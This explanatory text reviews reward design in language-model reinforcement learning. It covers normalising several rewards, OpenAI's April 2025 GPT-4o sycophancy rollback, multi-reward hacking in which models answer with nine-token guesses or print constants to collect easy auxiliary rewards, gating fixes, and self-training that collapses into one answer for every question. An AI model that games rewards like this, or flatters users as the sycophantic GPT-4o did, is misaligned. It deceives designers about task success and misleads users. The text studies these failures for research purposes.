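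Another group's paper, *Two is better than one* (2026), found a benefit from separate normalisation in a more controlled comparison. It used the same prompts, settings and seeds for both methods and changed only the advantage calculation. The model stayed near its peak accuracy with separate normalisation, but with the plain combination its accuracy peaked early and then declined.

### Verma's failed runs

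Verma had no success using a similar method to train a search agent, which looks up information over several steps before it answers. The method is also called GDPO, short for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and like NVIDIA's GDPO it normalises each reward separately within the group. The book distinguishes it from NVIDIA's method, but also calls the idea a published method. The five rewards covered the correctness of the answer, its grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and the agent's actions.

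None of the four versions did better than an earlier agent trained on a single combined reward:

| Version | Outcome | Verma's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Failed | The separate rewards diluted one another |
| G2 | Crashed or became unstable | The rewards conflicted |
| G3 | Ran out of memory around step 213, without learning | Faulty implementation and no benefit |
| G4 | Had learned nothing by about step 250 | The correctness signal was too weak |

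Dilution is a plausible explanation. With five uncorrelated rewards at equal weights, correctness correlates with the advantage at only 0.45 and has an effective weight of 20%. The earlier agent's combined reward rewarded good behaviour only when the answer was correct, so correctness already took priority.

Verma puts more emphasis on correlation. Agents that search well also tend to be well grounded but cost more, so an update that rewards good searching partly cancels one that rewards low cost. A plain sum has the same conflict, although a reward with a much larger spread can hide it. Correcting for correlation may not resolve the conflict. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes such a correction, but adding it to NVIDIA's GDPO multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same factor, which leaves the balance between the rewards unchanged. The paper claims that the two methods are compatible, but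 not that combining them is generally better.

How much can four runs show? Verma's own rule for comparing two methods gives the number of runs that each needs:

n ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs with different seeds, and Δ is the difference the comparison should detect. With Verma's typical σ of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99. A complete failure to learn is a much larger difference, so a single run could be enough to show that something went wrong. But a single run can't show whether the method or a programming error caused the failure. One of the four versions crashed, and another ran out of memory. The book also lists the best results of the first two as not measured.

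These runs are therefore weak evidence against NVIDIA's GDPO, for which Liu and colleagues report repeated runs on a different task. They still suggest caution about giving every reward equal influence. Verma agrees that a model trained on a sum of rewards tends to follow the one with the highest variance, but recommends making sure correctness keeps its priority before normalising anything else.

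Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation when one goal, such as safety, matters more than another, such as style. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains models to act as caregivers, criticises GDPO for treating safety as just one of five normalised rewards. Developers can apply unequal weights after normalisation. With two uncorrelated rewards and weights of 3 and 1, the correlations with the advantage are 0.95 and 0.32, whatever the original units. (Weights can still fail when one reward is much easier to earn, as the next section explains.)

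### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

Adding a reward can also change a model that millions of people already use. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thought had gone wrong.

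OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The update also made other changes, including to the model's use of fresher data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

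The formula for the correlations shows how this could happen even when the rewards have the same scale and nobody lowers the primary reward's coefficient. A primary reward used alone has a correlation of 1 with the advantage. Adding an uncorrelated reward with the same spread reduces this to 0.71, and adding a negatively correlated one reduces it further.

OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the rewards, how much each reward varied or which training algorithm it used, so outsiders can't tell whether variance was the problem. It also didn't report retraining the model without the user ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment. Its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

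OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. These tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training. They were a poor check on the new reward because a model that had learned to please users would score well on both the reward and the A/B tests.

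Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

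OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release. These measures make it more likely that someone will notice when a reward has gained too much influence, but they don't change how the training adds up the rewards.

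## What happens when one reward is easier to earn than the main one?

When one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model can learn to collect the easy one and neglect the other, even if both are on the same scale. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with one point for a correct answer to a maths problem and one point for an answer shorter than 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, the model replied "1" in eight tokens. The correct answer is 4, which a copy of the model trained on correctness alone worked out in 205 tokens.

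Under this reward, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. The primary reward here is for correctness, which is the goal of the task, and the auxiliary reward is for brevity, which is a desired extra. Li and colleagues use the term multi-reward hacking for cases where the behaviour that maximises the combined reward is worse, by the designers' own standard, than some other behaviour.

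### A choice between an easy and a hard action

Their theoretical model has a single prompt, two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and three actions. One action earns nothing. The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward, while the hard action is an attempt at the primary reward and can fail. The compatibility η is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and the success rate ρ is the chance that the hard action earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

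| Outcome | Easy action | Hard action |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | η | η |
| Auxiliary reward only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Primary reward only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The hard action sometimes earns nothing, while the easy one always earns something. If training adds up the two rewards, the easy action therefore has the higher average:

easy − hard = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)

The easy action earns more on average than the hard one whenever η and ρ are both below 1. With a compatibility of 0.1 and a success rate of 0.9, the easy action earns 1.10 on average and the hard one 1.01.

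Suppose the designers actually value the primary reward nine times as much as the auxiliary one, so that the true reward is 0.9 times the primary plus 0.1 times the auxiliary. The easy action earns the primary reward 10% of the time and the hard action 91% of the time, so their true values are:

easy: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.19

hard: 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.83

Li and colleagues calculated how GRPO would train an agent that starts with a 45% chance of choosing the hard action, 5% for the easy one and 50% for the one that earns nothing. At first the hard action becomes more likely. Both useful actions earn more than the average reward, and the hard one gets more reinforcement because the agent chooses it more often. Once the useless action has almost disappeared, the average is close to what the hard action earns, so only the easy action still earns clearly more than average. The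 easy action then reaches a probability of 99% after about 10,000 updates. The true reward rises early in training and then falls towards 0.19.

Li and colleagues prove that the easy action wins in the end from any starting point. Their theorem assumes that:

- the combining rule treats the two rewards alike, and one reward scores higher than none
- η and ρ are both below 1
- every update equals its average, with no noise from sampling
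- the agent chooses among three fixed actions on one prompt, so nothing it learns carries over to other prompts

The theorem also gives no useful information about how quickly the takeover happens. With a success rate of 0.5, a compatibility of 0.8 and an unfavourable start, it takes about a million updates, far more than a real training run has.

Whether the takeover counts as hacking depends on what the designers want. If they value the two rewards at w_P and w_A, the hard action is better only when ρw_P is greater than w_A, where ρ is the hard action's success rate. With values of 0.9 and 0.1, that means any success rate above 11%. If they value both rewards equally, the easy action is the right choice and the sum correctly rewards it.

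### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on difficult maths problems. Each run lasted 500 steps, after which they tested the model on 1,498 new problems, with four attempts at each. The training reward combined correctness with one of two auxiliary rewards. One rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens, which are sometimes correct. The other rewarded negative final answers, to imitate a faulty grader, although the right answer is negative in only about 5% of problems.

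The results for the larger model are below. As before, pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds.

| Training | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: tokens | Negative: pass@4 | Negative: share of negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Sum, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.212 | 9 | 0.039 | 100% |
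| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Lagrangian constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |
| Each reward normalised (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| PG-OT | 0.203 | 9 | 0.040 | 100% |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

(PG-OT scores a response by its distance from the best trade-offs between the rewards in its group.)

With the brevity reward, every method except gating produced a model that guesses in nine tokens. Its single-attempt accuracy is 0.207, barely below its pass@4 of 0.220, so it gets almost the same problems right every time. This model would score highly on consistency.

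The guessing model still does better than the untrained one, probably because the test capped responses at 512 tokens. The untrained model averaged 497, so many of its solutions must have been cut off before the answer.

The guessing model, which was trained on the summed reward, has the highest average total, at 1.21 points per response. The model trained with gating averages 1.14, and the one trained on correctness alone averages 0.70.

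Li and colleagues report one result per method and model, so they don't show how much results vary between random seeds. However, one additional method effectively repeats the sum experiment, because it combines the rewards through a smooth "and" function that gives exactly the same advantages as the sum when rewards are 0 or 1. Its accuracies were within 0.01 of the sum's in all four Qwen3 comparisons, so the collapse is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

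A length reward doesn't always have this effect. In NVIDIA's GDPO experiments, plain GRPO also gave correctness and length equal weight, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept most of its accuracy on AIME. The length limit was 4,000 tokens, enough for a proper solution to many problems. In the theoretical model's terms, compatibility was much higher, so any takeover would be slower.

### Programs and larger models

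For programming, Li and colleagues collected 3,741 training problems and 185 test problems whose reference solutions need at least 10 milliseconds on a large input. A program earned the primary reward only if it passed every test. One auxiliary reward was for running times under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs achieve. The other was for times under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in the tests achieved.

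| Qwen3-4B | Under 60 ms: pass@4 | Under 60 ms: mean time | Under 3 ms: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.459 | 383 ms | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.593 | 486 ms | 0.593 |
| Sum | 0.350 | 63 ms | 0.108 |
| Each reward normalised (MO-GRPO) | 0.372 | 49 ms | 0.123 |
| Gating | 0.595 | 434 ms | 0.585 |

Here the summed reward made the model worse than before training. The smaller model, trained with the 3-millisecond reward, solved none of the test problems. In one example, its program printed a constant without reading the input. With only 185 problems, the differences between gating and rewarding correctness alone are too small to matter, but the losses under the other methods are large enough to matter.

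Larger models and another model family also failed with the negative-answer reward. On an easier set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a pass@4 of 0.873 before training. Training on correctness raised it to 0.926, while training on the sum lowered it to 0.075. Qwen3-30B-A3B did about as well as it did with correctness-only training for most of the run, so the reward would have looked safe if the run had stopped early. Its single-attempt accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for correctness-only training.

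The brevity results are less uniform. The 30-billion-parameter model could use up to 512 tokens for a short answer. Early on it gave nine-token guesses, but it recovered and ended with an accuracy of 0.579. Some of the Llama runs kept accuracies between 0.55 and 0.62 by reasoning within a 128-token limit, compared with 0.766 when correctness was the only reward. The harm from an easy reward therefore depends on whether the model can still do the task while earning it.

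On very hard problems, a collapse can also go unnoticed because accuracy may fall only slightly. Li and colleagues trained a small Llama model on problems it rarely solved. When they rewarded correctness alone, its accuracy reached 20.1%. When they used the sum of the rewards, the model ended up making eight-token guesses, which were right 17.2% of the time.

### Why the obvious repairs failed

The simplest fix is to give the auxiliary reward a small weight, such as 0.1 against 0.9 for the main reward. This worked on Qwen3-4B with the negative-answer reward, where pass@4 was 0.616. On the smaller model, every weight that Li and colleagues tried between 0.1 and 0.5 led to almost 100% negative answers, though this took longer with the smaller weights. With the brevity reward, a weight of 0.1 failed on both models.

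The cause is a step in GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose a prompt is so hard that none of eight responses is correct, and two of them are short. The short ones score 0.1 and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation, with n in the denominator, is 0.043, so each short response has an advantage of:

(0.1 − 0.025) / 0.043 = 1.73

A weight of 1 or 0.001 would give the same 1.73, because the weight scales the numerator and denominator equally. The small weight matters only in groups that contain a correct response. If one of the six long responses had been correct and earned 0.9, its advantage would be 2.62, and each of the two short ones would have an advantage of −0.13. But Qwen3-4B initially got only 4.8% of its attempts right, so at least two thirds of groups of eight would contain no correct response.

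GRPO failed to maximise even the reward it was given, which is worse than a badly chosen trade-off. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the guessing model earns an average reward of 0.28, while the model trained only on correctness would earn 0.47 by the same formula.

In the theoretical model, leaving out the division restores the effect of the weights. The hard action then wins whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below its success rate, ρ. With an auxiliary weight of 0.1 and a primary weight of 0.9, it would win at any success rate above 11%. Li and colleagues tested training without the division only with equal weights, so it is unclear whether leaving it out and using unequal weights would work in practice.

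Taking the minimum of the two rewards should be safer, because a short wrong answer earns nothing. The theorem doesn't cover this rule. But a long correct answer also earns nothing, and with the negative-answer reward, a model can earn a reward only on the 5% of problems with a negative solution. The smaller model stalled at a pass@4 of 0.387, and the larger one learned to give mostly negative answers.

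When the second reward is for brevity, taking the minimum of the two rewards gives credit only to answers that are both short and correct, and a blind guess is the easiest way to produce one occasionally. The model trained this way gave short correct answers 20.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the gated model. The gated model's behaviour would therefore have scored higher under the minimum, but training settled on guessing before reaching it.

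A Lagrangian constraint adjusts the auxiliary weight during training, raising it while the model misses a target and lowering it once the model meets the target. Here the target was for half of the responses to earn the auxiliary reward. Once they did, the weight dropped to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. By then it was usually too late for accuracy to recover, presumably because a model that writes only short guesses produces no long solutions for the primary reward to reinforce. In the Llama runs with the brevity reward, however, the constraint kept accuracy above 0.6, close to what gating achieved. The constraint set a minimum for the wrong reward, brevity instead of accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that constraints in general fail.

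MO-GRPO balances the rewards but doesn't prioritise correctness. In a group without a correct response, all the correctness scores are equal and contribute nothing, while the normalised brevity scores count in full. In the theoretical model, with a success rate of 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO always ends with the easy action if compatibility is below about 0.18. If compatibility is higher, the outcome depends on the starting point. Li and colleagues didn't test GDPO.

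Most of these runs omitted GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Adding a weak penalty to the sum didn't prevent the collapse. A penalty 100 times stronger did, but it also prevented almost all learning. Accuracy with the brevity reward was 0.054, compared with 0.049 before training.

### Paying for the extra only when the answer is correct

The method that worked pays an auxiliary reward only to responses that have earned the primary one, which is known as gating. For a primary reward R_P and auxiliary rewards R_k, Li and colleagues use:

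reward = R_P × (1 + Σ λ_k R_k) / (1 + Σ λ_k)

Each λ_k sets the size of a bonus, and the denominator keeps the maximum at 1. With one auxiliary reward and λ = 1, the rules compare as follows:

| Response | Sum ÷ 2 | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Minimum | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
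| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only gating gives no reward for a short wrong answer but still rewards a long correct one. If no response in a group is correct, all of them get the same reward, so dividing by the standard deviation has no differences to magnify. In the earlier example with a compatibility of 0.1, the hard action now earns 0.505 on average and the easy one 0.10. Li and colleagues prove that training comes to favor the hard action from any starting point, as long as that action sometimes succeeds and the two rewards don't always occur together.

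On Qwen3-4B, gating produced answers averaging 175 tokens, 44% shorter than with training on correctness alone. Pass@4 was about 5 points lower, at 0.581, and single-attempt accuracy fell by more, from 0.503 to 0.438. With the negative-answer reward, which adds almost nothing useful, the gated model matched the correctness-only model.

Giving the brevity bonus only to correct answers doesn't stop the model from giving short wrong ones. About 37% of responses were short and wrong after training with this gated bonus, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length, so the formula doesn't encourage the model to keep thinking when a problem needs more work. The bonus for short correct answers apparently taught the model to be brief in general.

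The size of the bonus mattered less. On the smaller model, Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4, and accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, compared with 0.310 when they rewarded correctness alone. Gating also worked when they combined correctness, brevity and negative answers in one reward. The larger model's accuracy was 0.452 with gating, whereas the plain sum led to short negative answers and an accuracy of 0.018.

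*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) provides some separate evidence for gating. It compared a length reward for correct answers only with one for all answers, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and otherwise identical training settings. Restricting the reward to correct answers gave better accuracy and shorter output. The paper attributes this to conflicting signals, since the ungated reward gives short wrong answers and long correct ones similar scores. In that experiment the ungated reward led to longer answers instead of nine-token guesses, so the same design flaw can have different effects.

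### Choosing which reward to trust

Gating requires a decision about which reward comes first. For maths problems this is obvious, but Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose when it isn't. They call the chosen reward the anchor and select it as follows:

1. Train a separate copy of the original model on each reward alone, for 300 steps.
2. Have each copy answer 256 new prompts.
3. For every token a copy writes, take the logarithm of its probability under the copy divided by its probability under the original model. The average is the copy's drift.
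4. Make the reward with the smallest drift the anchor, discard the copies and start the real training from the original model.

The idea is that the original model almost never writes a shortcut such as a nine-token guess, so a reward that encourages one makes the model drift a long way. On Qwen3-4B, the drift was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. Across all the Qwen3 settings, auxiliary rewards caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much drift as correctness, so the procedure always chose correctness.

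This works only if drift is measured on text the copies write. When Li and colleagues used text from the original model instead, brevity scored 0.15 and correctness 0.68, which would have made brevity the anchor. The original model's text contains almost no nine-token guesses, so measuring drift on it misses how strongly a copy now prefers them.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee a good reward. Suppose a third component rewards a format that every response already has. Training on it alone changes nothing, so its drift is zero and it becomes the anchor. The gate is then always open, and the formula adds up correctness and brevity just as the plain sum does. When designers know which reward is primary, it is safer for them to choose it as the anchor themselves.

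The other limits they state are that the method needs a single primary reward, that the extra training runs take time, and that the proofs cover only two rewards with values of 0 or 1. They also chose artificial auxiliary rewards to make the conflict easy to measure, so the experiments show how such a collapse happens but not how often it happens in commercial training.

### Verma's search agent

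A less controlled case comes from the search agent that Verma trained before the failed attempts at normalising each reward separately. Its reward was a weighted sum of the same five parts:

reward = F1 + a × grounding − b × cost − c × redundancy − d × invalid actions

F1 measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer. The last three parts penalise excessive searching, repeated searches and malformed commands. A wrong answer could still earn the points for grounding and avoid the penalties.

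At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, its training reward had reached about 0.50 and its grounding score 88%, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Verma writes that reward and accuracy separated at step 1,302, but the book's timeline shows the split by step 1,000 and lists step 1,302 as a general collapse, in which responses grew too long and were cut off. Doubling the maximum length didn't prevent another collapse at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the form of the reward was at fault, because changing the weights would still leave some way to earn points for wrong answers.

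The replacement was a gradual gate:

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (grounding and the three penalties)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1, so the multiplier in front of the bracket is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for one with an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one. A good reason to use a smooth gate is that it gives partial credit to answers that are nearly right. Verma argues instead that the gate must be smooth to keep the reward differentiable. But GRPO never differentiates the reward, and training worked well with Li and colleagues' all-or-nothing gate.

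Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, but this is one practitioner's account, with limited evidence. In a comparison without the gate, the agent "survives but worse", a milder result than the original collapse. The best agent also used another technique to keep its outputs varied, so its performance can't be attributed to the gate alone. Two 500-question evaluations of that agent gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't established the cause of this difference, which is larger than the fall in accuracy that first revealed the problem.

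The comparisons also suggest that removing auxiliary rewards can be harmful. An agent trained on F1 alone searched far too often and collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on correctness alone was stable, but those models answered in one step and had no search tool to overuse.

If penalties apply only when the answer is correct, an agent that has already failed can repeat the same search without losing points. For longer tasks, Verma therefore recommends always applying penalties for unsafe actions, invalid commands and loops, and making only the rewards for extras such as efficiency depend on a correct answer.

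With a gate, a model also learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers are wrong, because every reward is then zero. For a model that never succeeds, Verma advises training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

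## What happens when agreement with itself is the model's reward?

Gating requires a way to tell whether an answer is correct, but many questions have no answer key, so some researchers use consistency instead. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the most common answer. This can raise accuracy a good deal at first. But a model can also agree with itself perfectly by giving the same answer to every question, and some long training runs have ended with the model doing this.

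### Training on the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a test without showing them the answers, then measured accuracy on the same questions. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Responses with that answer earn 1 and all others earn 0.
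4. GRPO updates the model using 32 of the responses.

The updated model then votes in the next round, so the answers that count as correct can change during training. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training. AMC and MATH-500, like AIME, are sets of maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
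| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Voting helps because a majority can be right more often than a single response. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and all its wrong responses give the same wrong answer. The majority of 65 responses is then right about 95% of the time. If the model is correct only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 5% of the time. In practice, wrong responses often differ from one another, so the correct answer can win with far fewer than half the votes.

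*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, more responses make the vote steadier but can't correct it on questions where the model usually prefers the wrong answer. The votes alone don't reveal which questions those are.

### Gains from wrong votes

Accuracy can improve even when the majority is usually wrong. Zuo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer on AIME 2024 was correct for only 37% of problems at first, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. A wrong response correctly receives a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if that answer is also wrong.

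A high share of correct rewards is weaker support for the method than it appears. The untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses. If all the responses to a question with that split are wrong, about 83% of the rewards are still correct, because the responses that lost the vote are correctly marked wrong. But training reinforces only the wrong responses that won the vote.

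Some of the gain probably has little to do with choosing the right answer. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 32.5% of those at the second-hardest of five levels, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle on the easy ones. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its average response had shrunk from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the original ones may have been cut off before the model stated an answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that also attributes early gains to learning the correct output format.

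In an extreme test, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer to each was wrong. The majority votes soon matched none of the correct answers, yet accuracy rose on two separate sets of maths problems. The training must have taught the model something useful other than the answers to those problems.

### The same answer to every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied much the same method to larger training sets and tested the models on different problems. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first improved about as fast as a copy trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level the other copy eventually reached.

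Accuracy then collapsed while the self-awarded reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with 1 and a few incoherent tokens. One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and the number 1. Because its answer never changed, the model would count as perfectly reliable by Princeton's measure of outcome consistency.

He and colleagues derive part of the explanation from the training formula. Let p be the share of responses that give the majority answer, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. If training fully maximised the reward in each round, the odds of the majority answer would be multiplied by the same factor every time:

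new p / (1 − new p) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

If the factor is 2, a share of 40% grows to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% in four rounds. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, and the proof assumes that the same answer keeps winning the vote. In a related experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong.

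This explains why a model becomes certain of its mistakes, but not why it gives the same answer to unrelated questions. That happens because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes "1" more likely on one question can make it more likely on others. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop that ends with the model giving the same answer to every input.

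The number of training problems affects whether training collapses. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 and 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that with few problems, a model can learn each answer separately without changing its general behaviour.

This may be why Zuo and colleagues saw no such collapse in their main results. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. MATH-500 has 500, but they made only 10 passes through it, whereas 600 steps on 512 problems amount to about 37 passes.

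*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simplified mathematical model. When a run collapses, the self-assigned reward rises to 0.999 while accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The probability of collapse rises from zero to one as the number of problems grows by a factor of three or four. The number of problems at which this transition occurs ranged from 189 to 8,740, depending only on the model's initial confidence.

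### Rewarding confidence

A model can also earn a reward for being confident in a single response, without any vote. He and colleagues compared majority voting with four confidence rewards, two of them based on entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty here. Accuracy eventually fell with all five, but in different ways:

| Reward | What it favours | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
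| Self-certainty | Token choices far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Entropy (two versions) | Low average uncertainty per token | Repetitive text |

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so length alone lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty, but repeated text is easy to predict, so a model can raise the average by repeating itself.

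Researchers disagree about how safe self-certainty is. It was among the slowest to decline in the comparison by He and colleagues, who tuned each method separately. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that it led to collapse in every setting they tried. In *Two is better than one*, a model trained on it alone produced templates of about 100 tokens. Training length may explain some of the difference, since He and colleagues measured the slow decline over one pass through a large set, while Rahman and colleagues trained for much longer on 1,024 problems.

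Rahman and colleagues also found that majority voting helped only models that already had extra training in maths. It failed with Llama models, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for them when the training and test questions were the same. Voting worked much better with a small Llama model after two kinds of preparation: further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and worked examples that showed the reasoning as well as the solution. Examples with only the solution did not have this effect.

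### Delaying the collapse

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, with correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on their other tests peaked at about the same point, so a small answer key was enough to choose when to stop.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by the original model's accuracy or by how strongly its responses agreed with each other. The model did not collapse in three passes through the data. The reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement. They caution that longer training could still cause a collapse.

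Another option is to take majority votes from the original model once and keep those answers fixed. A model that always answers 1 then earns a reward only where the original majority was 1. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, this made training more stable and gave similar accuracy. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports, however, that after 20 steps the original model's votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's but produced much smaller updates. Fixed votes may therefore slow learning while preventing collapse.

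Other methods filter or reweight the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) reinforces an answer only when agreement is strong, and Wang and colleagues update the model more cautiously when the vote is split. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. But neither approach protects against a mistake that the model makes confidently.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* proposes a bonus for variety in the answers across different questions, which a model can't earn by always giving the same answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* keeps the majority reward but blocks updates on the tokens of the final answer, so that only the reasoning before it changes. Both methods aim to stop the model from giving the same answer to every question, but it can still become certain of a different wrong answer to each one.

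### Steadiness and range

Even with a correct answer key, training can make a model more consistent but narrow the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measured this range with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when k was large. The original models already produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

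An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 60% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first half 95% of the time and never solves the second.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| pass@128 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

When a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one, so GRPO usually has nothing to reinforce. Updates from easier problems can also make the successful approach even less likely.

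Without a term that rewards variety, a model can settle on a single correct path and lose no accuracy, but it doesn't have to, because alternating between two correct paths is just as accurate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) goes too far when it argues that, without such a term, any model with the highest expected accuracy always follows a single correct path.

How much a loss at large k matters is debatable, because a high pass@k may reflect luck. A model that guesses among four options has a pass@16 of 0.99. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* addresses this by checking some maths solutions by hand and by including programming tasks, where a guess rarely passes the tests. He et al. found that the number of steps a model could train on its own votes before collapsing predicted its gain from training more reliably than the gap between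 pass@256 and pass@1 did. But they compared only seven models. Three collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so the result may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups.

The loss also doesn't appear at every k. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight problems with correct answers, pass@4, pass@8 and pass@16 rose along with single-attempt accuracy. This is compatible with a loss at 128 or 1,024 attempts.

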